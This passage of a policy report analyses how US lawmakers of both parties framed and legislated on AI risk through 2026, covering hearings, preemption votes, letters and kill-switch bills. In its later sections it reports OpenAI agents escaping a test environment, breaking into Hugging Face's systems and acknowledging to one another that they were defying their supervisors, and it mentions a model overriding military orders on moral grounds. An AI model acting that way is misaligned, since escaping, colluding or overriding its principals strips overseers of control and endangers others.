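| Jill Tokuda | Democrat | June 2025 | China could lose control of its own AI | Treat loss of control as a danger from every country |
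| Seth Moulton | Democrat | June 2025 | Adversaries could put AI to extreme uses | Negotiate international limits |
| Bernie Sanders | Independent | February 2026 | A race could destroy jobs or the planet | Refuse to race |
| Ted Budd | Republican | March 2026 | China can spread AI quickly and broadly | Help American industry to adopt AI |

The argument for speed is that a country that falls behind loses influence over how others use AI. An authoritarian government with the best models could use them against its neighbours or its own people, and American safety rules would not bind it. If the United States alone paused, the most dangerous technology would be left to the least accountable developer. People who take frontier AI risk seriously need an answer to this argument, because the risk remains if only careful companies stop.

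Rivalry with China can also justify caution. If China might lose control of an AI system, Americans have a reason to want Chinese safety standards too, which they are unlikely to get without some kind of agreement. At the hearing, Beall distinguished the familiar contest for economic and military advantage, which the United States can win, from the race to superintelligence, in which everyone could lose even if America finishes first. A member who believes only in the first race will want to go faster, but one who believes in both may want to compete on chips and military uses while negotiating over superintelligence.

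Sanders rejected the race framing altogether on the Senate floor on 25 February 2026. He said no country should compete to put millions of people out of work or to create an AI capable of wrecking the planet, calling this "not a race anyone should win", according to the Congressional Record. He called for a worldwide conversation but did not otherwise explain what America should do if China kept developing AI.

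### Extinction among other worries

Sanders spent much more of that speech on work and wealth than on existential risk. He asked who was pushing the technology and who would benefit, and named Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and other billionaires. He cited a report he had released as the senior minority member of the Senate's health and labour committee, which found that AI and robots could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within a decade. He also talked about teenagers who use chatbots as companions and a data centre in Louisiana that would use as much electricity as 1.2 million homes.

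In his argument about extinction, he said that the people building advanced AI admit they don't fully understand how it makes decisions. He added that experts including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, had told him there was a real chance that humans could lose control. He thought it was insane to build such a technology anyway.

Sanders proposed a ban on new AI data centres as a single response to all of these problems, saying it would "give democracy a chance to catch up". People who fear superintelligence or higher electricity bills can both support it. But the ban would leave existing data centres running and would not require anyone to test a model. It makes most sense as a way to give Congress more time, and its value depends on how Congress uses that time.

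No Republican answered him. The next senator to speak, Bernie Moreno of Ohio, moved the Senate to routine business, and the next statement in the Congressional Record is a tribute to a football player. The lack of a reply is weak evidence of what Republicans thought.

Members of both parties discussed AI at a House Oversight subcommittee roundtable on 16 April 2026, titled "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". They soon turned from national strength to their main worries. Many were anxious about Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company had limited to select customers because of its apparent ability to get past cybersecurity defences, AP reported.

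Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, accepted that AI was "not going anywhere" and then asked the most direct question about catastrophe, which was whether the AI race might mean engineering our own destruction. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us," but still wanted the government to fund safety research seriously. Eric Burlison of Missouri, also a Republican, had praised the industry at the start and asked instead what congressional districts could do to attract AI companies.

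Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, was hopeful about new cures and economic growth, but he had no faith that Congress would pass sensible guardrails. He imagined that in ten years "the house is on fire". Dave Min, the California Democrat who warned of a revolution, was also talking about what would happen if politicians failed to prepare. In the remarks AP quotes, neither man described a machine escaping control.

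The sharpest contrast was on military AI. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried that a model might stop American forces from taking lethal action because it had reached a "moral" conclusion. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, raised concerns about the Trump administration's use of AI in the war with Iran. A count of speeches about "military AI risk" would include both, although McGuire was worried about what the model might do and Ansari about how the administration was using it.

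### A hearing about benefits

On 3 March 2026, a Senate Commerce subcommittee held a hearing titled "Less Hype, More Help: AI That Improves Safety, Productivity, and Care". Its chair, Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, invited three industry witnesses and a researcher from the Brookings Institution. Budd opened by warning that China was in "a prime position to diffuse AI quickly and broadly", according to Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat*. Diffusion means the spread of AI through ordinary businesses, and a country could fall behind in it even if its laboratories had the best models.

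The word "safety" in the hearing's title did not refer to controlling advanced AI. Demetri Giannikopoulos of Rad AI, a medical technology company, testified that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable an estimated 800,000 Americans a year. He said AI tools were already helping doctors detect aortic tears and coordinate stroke treatment. Brittany Ng of the engineering company Siemens said industrial AI had halved machine downtime, and she asked lawmakers not to treat it like consumer AI.

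Budd asked all four witnesses whether it would help them to have government data that AI could readily use. Mark Muro, the Brookings researcher, wanted more federal money for research and for regional AI centres. Their remedies for the country's AI problem, data and investment, resemble the "enablement" responses that Chueri and Törnberg found in speeches about AI and work.

Legis1 describes Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin, the senior Democrat, as trying to balance innovation with concerns about lost jobs and biased algorithms. It does not quote her, so it is unclear whether she accepted Budd's optimism or challenged it. Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, had been clearer at another Commerce hearing in January, when she said Congress could not tell states "to stand down from protecting their kids". Her objection to preemption also did not concern frontier AI risk.

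Only a few cases are available, but they suggest that members' language depends on who testifies as well as on party. Republicans chaired the Commerce hearing, where the tone was cheerful, but they also chaired the China hearing and the Oversight roundtable, where members asked about catastrophe. Beall testified at both of those, and the Commerce hearing had no witness like him. Blumenthal went from talking about jobs in May 2023 to talking about extinction in July, after reading testimony from Amodei, Bengio and Russell.

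### Acting before or after the harm

In discussing AI, Democrats Blumenthal and Coons and Republicans Graham and Hawley all said that Congress had failed to control social media in time. Graham described a mother who reports three times that an app is being used to bully her child, gets no response, loses the child to suicide and then cannot sue the company.

Hawley concluded from that shared regret that ordinary people should not have to depend on Washington. Congress had talked for years about Big Tech and done nothing, so he wanted to let citizens sue the companies themselves. Lawsuits don't require officials to predict how a new technology will go wrong, and the threat of damages gives companies a reason to be careful. Kennedy's warning about ignorant lawmakers strengthens the argument for lawsuits. A bad rule could also do harm that nobody notices, such as when a disease goes undiagnosed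 because the rule delayed an AI tool that would have caught it. Republicans who want to move quickly can reasonably say that their opponents count the deaths AI might cause but not those it might prevent.

The Democrats' best reply is that a court acts only after someone has been hurt. Acting afterward may be good enough for fraud or a faulty product, but it is of little use against an engineered pandemic, which could kill millions before any trial began, and of no use against extinction. Blumenthal also pointed out that the safety promises companies had made to the White House in July 2023 were vague and unenforceable. Coons said that existing regulators lacked the necessary money and legal powers. If so, an agency with the power to block releases has to check the most dangerous models before they come out.

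Lawsuits and licences suit different kinds of harm. A lawsuit requires an identifiable victim, a defendant and a functioning court, while licensing requires an agency that can recognise a dangerous model in advance. Graham wanted both, telling Altman that people can sue the maker of a faulty ladder and that there are also standards for making ladders.

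## What bills, votes and letters show

By August 2026 Congress had created neither the licensing agency that Graham wanted nor the right to sue AI companies that Hawley wanted. Members had written hundreds of AI bills, passed very few, and signed letters to the White House and to companies. They divided less cleanly by party in these acts than in their speeches. Republicans and Democrats readily joined in requesting studies, plans and briefings. They had much more trouble agreeing on who should make binding rules, and Republicans disagreed about that among themselves.

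### The text of 204 bills

"When AI Meets AI", an article by Heonuk Ha of the University of Michigan in the journal *AI & Society*, examines 204 AI bills from the 117th and 118th Congresses (2021 to 2024). Ha selected the bills mainly with criteria and data from the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute. He told the Niskanen Center that 113 of the bills came from the House and 91 from the Senate, and that Democrats sponsored roughly 70% of the total.

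That is a large lead, but it isn't comparable to an attention share because it doesn't account for how many bills each party introduced overall. Democrats also controlled the Senate for all four years and the House for the first two, so they had more reason to write bills in the hope of passing them.

Ha worked from official summaries, usually 50 to 100 words long. He first used topic modelling, in which software groups texts by the words they share, and the researcher chooses the number of groups and decides what each one means. Ha tried several numbers and settled on five topics: technology and innovation, government operations and content regulation, research and education, data governance, and healthcare and human services. He then scored the tone of each summary with a dictionary of positive and negative words.

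Democrats' bills focused more on education and public welfare, while Republicans' bills focused more on national security, defence and reducing risk. Democrats' bills were more positive overall, and House bills were more positive than Senate bills. Ha suggested that senators may be more cautious because they have longer terms and broader constituencies, and that Democrats may be more positive because many represent cities.

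The party difference may simply reflect what the bills are about. A summary about helping students benefit from AI uses many positive words, and one about stopping an enemy's AI attack uses many negative ones, even if the two sponsors hold the same view of the technology. Comparing the parties' tone within each topic would help separate subject from attitude. Ha acknowledged that summaries leave out detail, that his topic labels were subjective, and that counting positive and negative words can miss context.

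His result appears to support the out-party prediction, since Republicans wrote the gloomier bills while a Democrat was president, but none of the five topics isolates frontier AI risk. A bill about a faulty drone, for example, would also sound gloomy. Treating the two Congresses as one period may also hide a change between them. Lenhart (2023), in *Federal Legislative Proposals Pertaining to Generative AI (118th)*, called the new framing of "near-term" and "existential" risks the major shift of the preceding months.

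Research on state legislatures also suggests that party differences depend on the kind of bill. Chinnu Parinandi of the University of Colorado and his colleagues identified 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022 and sorted them by hand. He told the Niskanen Center that Democrats were more interested in bills to protect consumers, such as a ban on software that rejects job applicants because of their names. Bills without such protections, many of them meant to attract investment, showed no clear party pattern. A sample with many investment bills would therefore make the parties look more alike than one with many consumer protection bills.

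### Laws inside defence acts

*Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* (Narayanan and Rathinam, 2025), from the Emerging Technology Observatory, examines 147 AI-related enactments from January 2020 to March 2025. AGORA is a collection of AI laws and policies. Most of the 147 came from National Defense Authorization Acts, the yearly laws that set military policy and authorise military spending.

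Many of these 147 enactments are sections of larger laws, so members did not vote on each one separately. The defence act for 2026 contained 37 AI-related sections, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA AI Governance Tracker Roundup 4*.

Narayanan and Rathinam don't say how many of the enactments concern frontier AI risk, and their categories are too broad to work it out. Their "safety" group combines a review of ways to protect against AI-enabled biological attacks, which is about frontier AI risk, with unrelated efforts to keep military systems working without GPS. More than half of the enactments under security, the most common risk-related concept, addressed cybersecurity, but one of those was an evaluation of security products for the military's mobile devices.

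Congress was doing more to prepare to use AI than to restrict it. Most of the 147 measures ordered studies and assessments, supported research or brought experts together, and very few set performance requirements for AI systems.

A vote for a defence act is almost no evidence of a member's view of AI, because Congress regards these acts as essential and they usually pass with strong support from both parties. Tikhonovsky's *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions* describes the AI provisions in the December 2024 act as the first and probably the only ones that the 118th Congress passed. Those provisions mostly directed defence agencies to start pilot programmes and adopt AI. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 also passed as part of a defence act, as the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* notes.

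The most prominent bipartisan success outside defence is the Take It Down Act. NOTUS reports that it blocks the publication of nonconsensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones. The act shows that the parties can legislate together on an AI harm with obvious victims, but that harm is not a frontier AI risk.

### The two reports of 2024

*How New Issues Become Polarized* describes 2017 to 2022 as a period when AI policy offered opportunities for bipartisan work. Groups from both parties were still cooperating in 2024.

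In May 2024, Democratic senators Chuck Schumer and Martin Heinrich and Republican senators Mike Rounds and Todd Young published a road map for AI policy. They wanted the government to spend far more on AI research, and they encouraged Senate committees to consider how to test risky systems. The road map is one of the clearest signs of bipartisan interest in frontier AI risk, but the senators left it to the committees to define AGI, judge how likely and how dangerous it would be, and then develop a policy.

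The evenly split House task force, led by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu, published its report in December. Its members favoured small steps through the agencies that already regulate each industry. They described benefits and drawbacks of preemption without calling for a general ban on state AI laws.

Neither chamber voted on these reports, and a group that writes by consensus can leave out whatever divides it. The Federal Bar Association noted before the 2026 midterms that Congress had yet to address most of the recommendations. The members who signed the reports agreed on them, but didn't have to choose between their proposals and their parties.

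### Ninety-nine votes and several reasons

In May 2025 the House passed a large budget bill by 215 votes to 214, with no Democratic support. One clause would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems", as quoted in *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*. Some Republicans may have voted for the bill without supporting the clause. Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known the clause was there and would have voted no if she had.

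State politicians from both parties objected to the ban on state AI laws, including 260 state lawmakers who signed an open letter. In the Senate, Republican Ted Cruz of Texas tried to save the ban by linking it to federal broadband money. He and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed on a shorter version with exceptions for laws that protect children and artists, but she then backed out. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 for her amendment to remove the ban. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

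The senators' public explanations had much less in common than their votes.

| Senator | Party | Reason given for opposing the ban or voting to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Marsha Blackburn | Republican | It could let large technology companies exploit children, creators and conservatives |
| Josh Hawley | Republican | Under federalism, states should be free to try different rules |
| Maria Cantwell | Democrat | States need their consumer protection laws, such as those on robocalls and deepfakes |
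| Ed Markey | Democrat | Congress should not sacrifice children and communities to enrich technology billionaires |
| Ted Cruz | Republican | His compromise had collapsed, though he still favoured limits on state AI laws |

None of these reasons is about engineered pandemics or loss of control. Blackburn didn't reject preemption in principle, but said Congress first had to pass national protections for children and privacy, which would themselves override state laws.

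The vote is weak evidence of agreement on risk because the senators were deciding who may regulate AI. A senator who thinks talk of extinction is science fiction could have voted against the ban to protect Tennessee's musicians. One who fears superintelligence could have opposed the ban to keep the only rules available, or supported it to make way for a stronger federal law. Once the ban was certain to fail, its remaining supporters gained nothing by voting for it.

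The vote shows agreement on a narrow point about how to respond. Almost no senator was willing to defend suspending state laws when Congress had put nothing in their place.

### What a cosponsor's name reveals

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would bar companies from deploying the most advanced AI systems unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations. The programme would examine dangers such as loss of control of the systems and their use as weapons. Hawley had already moved beyond lawsuits by September 2023, two months after the hearing at which he stressed the right to sue, when he and Blumenthal published a framework that called for an independent body to license advanced AI models.

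Other senators had also crossed party lines to propose federal oversight of frontier models. In December 2024, Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrats Jack Reed and Maggie Hassan, and the independent Angus King introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which would have created a federal office to review these models for dangers such as help with biological weapons. But these groups are small, and a bill with one sponsor from each party looks balanced even if the other 98 senators oppose it. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill had not become law by August 2026.

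A member cosponsors a bill by formally adding their name to someone else's bill. This is deliberate and public, so it is better evidence of a position than a passing remark. A member who cosponsors a bill on loss of control is at least willing to have voters, colleagues and companies know it. But members risk little by cosponsoring, since they can do it for many bills that will never reach a vote, and it does not commit them to vote for a later version.

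A name missing from a bill is even weaker evidence of a member's position, because the member may oppose the bill, prefer another one, or never have heard of it. Members also write bills to get noticed. The Federal Bar Association expected more of them to introduce AI bills before the midterms to stand out from their colleagues.

Bipartisan sponsorship is also common on AI and technology bills unrelated to frontier AI risk. For example, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists a bill on fraudulent online advertisements from Republican Daniel Meuser and Democrat Ruben Gallego. To tell whether frontier AI risk unites the parties unusually well, a researcher would have to compare the share of cosponsors from the other party on frontier AI risk bills with the share on the same sponsors' other bills. If Hawley's bills on other subjects attract as many Democrats, Democratic support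 for his AI bills is better explained by his sponsorship than by their subject.

### Why preemption divides Republicans

The proposal to block state AI laws returned within months. By early December 2025 Trump was pressing Congress to block them, and dozens of state attorneys general were urging it not to, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025). On 11 December Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify those it considered too burdensome. He also asked his advisers to recommend a federal law that would preempt state rules, with exceptions for matters such as child safety.

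An executive order cannot cancel a state law. The administration could sue or attach conditions to federal money, but a general ban on state AI laws would need an act of Congress.

Republicans usually favour both lighter regulation and more power for the states. When federal rules are stricter than state ones, repealing them serves both goals. But on AI, the states have moved first. Insurance Journal describes a Colorado law against discrimination by AI in housing, jobs and education, and a California law that makes major developers explain how they plan to reduce catastrophic risks. Republicans who want both fewer AI rules and more state power therefore have to choose between having the federal government override state laws and accepting rules such as California's.

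The case for preemption is strongest for a company that would otherwise have to follow dozens of conflicting laws for one model. A coalition led by the conservative group Americans for Prosperity also argued in *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026) that growing regulatory fragmentation threatens national security, and asked for a temporary ban while Congress develops national rules. Republican opponents can reply that "temporary" may last a long time if Congress fails to agree, and that Republican states have written AI laws too. Tennessee, Blackburn's state, protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices.

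Members who fear frontier AI are on both sides of the dispute over state rules. A dangerous model can harm people in every state, which is a good reason to pass a national rule but not to remove state rules before it exists.

Democrats look more united, partly because they were responding to a Republican president. No Republican had cosponsored the GUARDRAILS Act, the bill to repeal Trump's order. Yet five months before the order, every Republican senator except Tillis had voted to take the ban on state laws out of a budget bill. Unlike that vote, repealing the order would be a direct rebuke to Trump. Lee's argument that members treat a president's success as their party's success would explain the difference well, although some Republicans may have preferred the order's exceptions.

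### Thirty-five signatures on a letter

The best evidence of bipartisan concern about frontier AI is a letter of 13 May 2026 to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Republican Bob Latta of Ohio and Democrat Doris Matsui of California led it, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Plead for AI Vulnerability Disclosure Plan*. Nineteen House Republicans and 16 House Democrats signed the letter.

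Anthropic's Mythos model prompted the letter. The text, published by the Office of Representative Latta (2026), cites Anthropic's report that the model had found thousands of serious and previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. More than 99% of them had no fix when Anthropic announced the model in April. The signers also warned that general-purpose models might gain abilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear research, or to AI research, before the government could adapt.

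They made seven requests. One was for a process to detect sudden jumps in what models can do, including how well they help build their successors. Another was for a framework for deciding whether to publish dangerous findings, share them only with trusted defenders or keep them inside government. They also asked for plans for emergencies, such as the theft of a model or the release of a comparable one without effective safeguards.

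The signers made specific requests about severe dangers, but they mostly asked the government to plan and coordinate. They also asked for a voluntary framework for companies to give defenders early access. They did not propose licences or mandatory tests before release, took no side on preemption, and did not mention human extinction or systems that escape control. These omissions probably made it easier for Erin Houchin and Krishnamoorthi to both sign. Houchin, an Indiana Republican, wants a single national standard, while Krishnamoorthi had said that AI should not be released until it is known to be safe.

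The signers described China as likely to steal advanced models and American leadership in AI as worth preserving. A word count would detect the China-race frame in this text, which both Democrats and Republicans endorsed.

Thirty-five members are 8% of the House, and people who join such a letter probably care about the subject already. On the same day, Republican senator Jim Banks of Indiana wrote to administration officials about the risks of advanced AI, including Mythos. He began by commending them for how they had managed the new threats (Office of Senator Banks, *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight*, 2026). He described a "dual mandate" to win the race against China while dealing with security challenges (Axios, *AI+ Government*, 2026). Banks and the House members had much the same worry, but he presented the administration as already handling it well.

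### One draft law, six explanations

On 4 June 2026 Obernolte and Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act for public comment. They had not yet formally introduced the bill. The draft mainly concerned developers of frontier models, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), and would also have limited states' power to regulate AI developers.

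Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. The legal research group LawAI reports that Trahan said the announcement of Mythos's cyber abilities motivated her to support the bill. Evidence about a model seems to have made a compromise on state laws more acceptable, at least to her. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined the release, and all six explained their support in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Representative Obernolte, 2026).

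| Member | Party | Main concern | What the draft would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Obernolte | Republican | AI is advancing rapidly | Promote innovation, protect against new risks and keep America in the lead |
| Scott Franklin | Republican | AI is changing the economy and national security | Make advanced AI more transparent and accountable |
| Erin Houchin | Republican | Fifty different state laws could leave America behind China | Set one national standard and let states protect children |
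| Lori Trahan | Democrat | Threats to security, safety and workers are growing daily | Protect workers and hold the most powerful systems to account |
| Suhas Subramanyam | Democrat | The country needs a plan for security and workers | Start a bipartisan discussion and keep America a leader in the AI race |
| Scott Peters | Democrat | AI is advancing quickly | Take a first step, though not a complete one |

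Houchin and Trahan fit the party pattern that earlier studies of speech suggest. Houchin started with China and the burden of state laws, and Trahan with danger and jobs. The other four are harder to tell apart by party. Without their names, a reader might well put Subramanyam and Franklin in the wrong parties, because Subramanyam spoke of the AI race and Franklin said he had worked to get more money for the federal centre that evaluates AI models.

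Members can therefore support the same response for different reasons, as the senators did in the moratorium vote. The six, however, backed a detailed proposal about frontier models. Their agreement covers much more of the problem than that vote did, but involves far fewer people.

The House Democrats' AI commission criticised the draft as inadequate. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action and reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. The sponsors later introduced the draft's provisions on audits and transparency as a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

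### Letters after the summer's incidents

Members wrote again after OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tennessee Republican Andy Ogles and Illinois Democrat Delia Ramirez jointly asked OpenAI for a briefing on how the models had got around safeguards and why nobody had noticed sooner, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*.

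Senators were also unhappy with how the administration was restricting access to frontier models. In a letter of 4 August, they supported action against misuse and against misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). They asked what legal authority the administration was using and whether its approach might push customers towards Chinese models. They also asked for a framework in law for evaluating frontier models and said that clear standards would strengthen national security (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). Mark Warner and Adam Schiff, both Democrats, were worried about misaligned models as well as losing customers to China.

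In a letter on 10 August, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, urged the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, to immediately schedule open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies (Office of Representative Casar, 2026). The letter called advanced models "a clear risk to the safety and security of the American people". Casar was in the minority, so he could not call the hearings himself.

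## How the parties responded to the AI warnings of autumn 2026

In September 2026, members of both parties heard the same frightening news about AI within a few days, and President Trump then called the danger a hoax in posts on 14 September. This allows a rough natural test of whether Republicans in Congress follow Trump in how they describe AI risk. If they do, Republicans who sounded worried before his posts should have sounded calmer afterwards.

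Alarm had been building since July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that more than a thousand agents took part, and that they acknowledged to one another that they were going against what their human supervisors had asked. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, quit the industry. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging AI companies to slow down. The Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* reports that he worried a swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said within hours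 that they agreed with him.

### The week before Trump's posts

Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* describes how members of both parties responded on 9 September, the day after Coxon quit. Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee, told Altman that it was investigating the break-in, and Richard Blumenthal also wrote to Altman about it. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, proposed a special session of Congress on AI. Ro Khanna called for a new federal agency like those for nuclear energy and aircraft, and Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, wanted urgent talks with China.

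Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said on television that day, "This is scary stuff." He and Amy Klobuchar hoped to advance a bill she was writing on catastrophic risks, such as nuclear or biological threats that AI makes possible. The bill would require developers to test their models with government experts.

But Cruz also shared posts questioning whether Coxon was coordinating with nonprofits that donate to liberal causes, as did David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. Cruz seems to have believed the danger was real while distrusting Coxon, and he took both positions before Trump's posts.

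The House leaders of the two parties were already further apart. On 13 September Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". He wanted a "partnership" with the companies (Gold and Wu, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, 2026). The same day Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said lawmakers needed to "act urgently" (ABC News, *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI*, 2026).

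### What the president said

In posts on 14 September, Trump wrote that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a hoax, and that only China was happy about the "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. He also wrote that the government already had great criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

A Republican could accept some of these claims and reject others. Jay Obernolte, for example, said he thought Trump was objecting to excessive regulation and not to all oversight, and that he shared that objection. This was a generous reading of a post that used the word "hoax", but it let Obernolte keep promoting his own bill without contradicting the president.

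Trump's position was less fixed than the posts suggest. He had earlier said he favoured kill switches, which let people shut an AI system down. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that later in September he signed a voluntary accord with the heads of six technology companies that included internal and external safety audits. Members who wanted to follow him could therefore either dismiss the danger or support a modest safeguard.

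### Republicans after 14 September

On 15 September Johnson said that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," he said of the companies, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Other House Republicans doubted the companies' motives. *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings As Regulation Debate Erupts* (Prior, 2026) quotes Troy Downing of Montana, a former software entrepreneur, as saying that any executive "crying gloom and doom" could stop the work in their own company, so "there's something else going on there". Brad Knott of North Carolina suspected big businesses of wanting government rules that would suppress their competitors. Sacks argued that the companies' wish to slow down was not purely altruistic, because they faced large legal claims if their products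 enabled a damaging cyberattack.

It is fair to suspect the companies' motives, since established firms can often afford regulation better than new ones. But Downing's argument overlooks that a company that pauses while its rivals continue may lose its customers and researchers. Johnson used the same reasoning about countries when he said the United States could not accept a moratorium because China would overtake it. If that is a good reason for America not to stop alone, it is also a reason for a company to want a rule that binds its competitors. And a selfish motive wouldn't make the warning false, because the break-in at Hugging Face had already happened.

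Other Republicans accepted that AI was dangerous but doubted that Congress could deal with it. Ralph Norman of South Carolina called the subject too complex. Jimmy Patronis of Florida said AI needed a kill switch but doubted that Congress had the expertise to direct an emerging technology. He wanted Congress to repeal Section 230, the law that protects technology companies from liability for what others post. In the Senate, Rick Scott of Florida pointed out that Congress had not even passed a budget. "So you think we're going to get AI done?" he asked, according to AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (2026).

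Thom Tillis of North Carolina openly rejected Trump's use of the word "hoax", although he thought regulation should begin with industry. Tillis was retiring, so he had less to fear from the president. Mike Lawler of New York, who was not retiring, held a press conference with Democrat Josh Gottheimer to promote a bill on "rogue" AI agents. Obernolte called recent incidents warning shots and said he feared a "Chernobyl moment".

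#### Kennedy's kill switch

Two days after Trump's posts, Louisiana Republican John Kennedy asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that any one senator can block. The bill would require developers of advanced AI to build in a kill switch that they would control. Kennedy warned that a model able to improve itself might escape human control, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

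Rand Paul of Kentucky, a fellow Republican, objected that such an open-ended requirement could cover search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence instead. Kennedy turned this down because another study could cause more delay.

The two senators disagreed mainly about how much Congress should understand before it acts, and neither called the danger a hoax. The procedure doesn't record votes, so it is unclear how many other senators agreed with Paul. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Kennedy had said passing an AI bill would be impossible before the midterms and probably also in the session after them.

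### Democrats between a ban and a test

On the day of Trump's posts, Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, demanded a classified briefing for all senators on frontier AI testing, China's access to advanced chips, and AI-enabled attacks on American infrastructure. "If Trump does not act, Congress must," he said. Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

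Democrats agreed that the danger was urgent but disagreed about what to do. Bernie Sanders had announced the most drastic proposal on 3 September, before Coxon quit. With Greg Casar of Texas, he proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI development. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that the pause would last until the government had set up an agency to protect the public from AI risks. According to the law firm, the bill defines superintelligence partly by the ability to speed up AI research, get into secured systems without permission and keep running when a human tries to shut it down. OpenAI's agents had arguably shown in July that they could get into secured systems without permission, so the ban could apply to systems much less capable than the word "superintelligence" suggests, depending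 on how the criteria combine.

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, sounded just as alarmed but proposed much less. He told CNN that if humans couldn't turn off rogue AI, they might as well move to an island and "wait for the apocalypse". The bill he wrote with Republican Nathaniel Moran would let companies keep developing advanced AI if they could shut it down.

| Bill | Lead sponsors | What it would do |
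|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | Let the Homeland Security Department order shutdowns of very large AI systems |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | Require audits and incident reports, and let the commerce secretary suspend a model in an emergency |
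| AI Emergency Button Act | Kennedy (Republican) | Require a kill switch that companies control |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hawley (Republican), Murphy (Democrat) | Let victims sue over hacking by AI agents |

The ban is the only one of these bills without a Republican among its lead sponsors. Members of both parties were therefore willing to regulate frontier AI while companies continued to build it, but the push to stop building it came mainly from the left of the Democratic caucus.

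The kill-switch bill also shows how hard it is to turn alarm into law. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it covers only systems that took more than $100 million of computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million from other users in the previous year. Those limits would address Paul's worry about prescription software. But the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that companies don't offer to others. The break-in began in an internal test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

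Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Senate Commerce, took a position between Sanders's and the industry's. On 7 October she published a framework for federal safety standards, continuous testing, and independent audits before a company releases a powerful model, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. She listed loss of human control among the dangers. Johnson had used China as a reason not to slow down, but Cantwell wanted a direct line to China for serious AI incidents, like the "red phone" of the Soviet era.

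### How the Senate talks stalled

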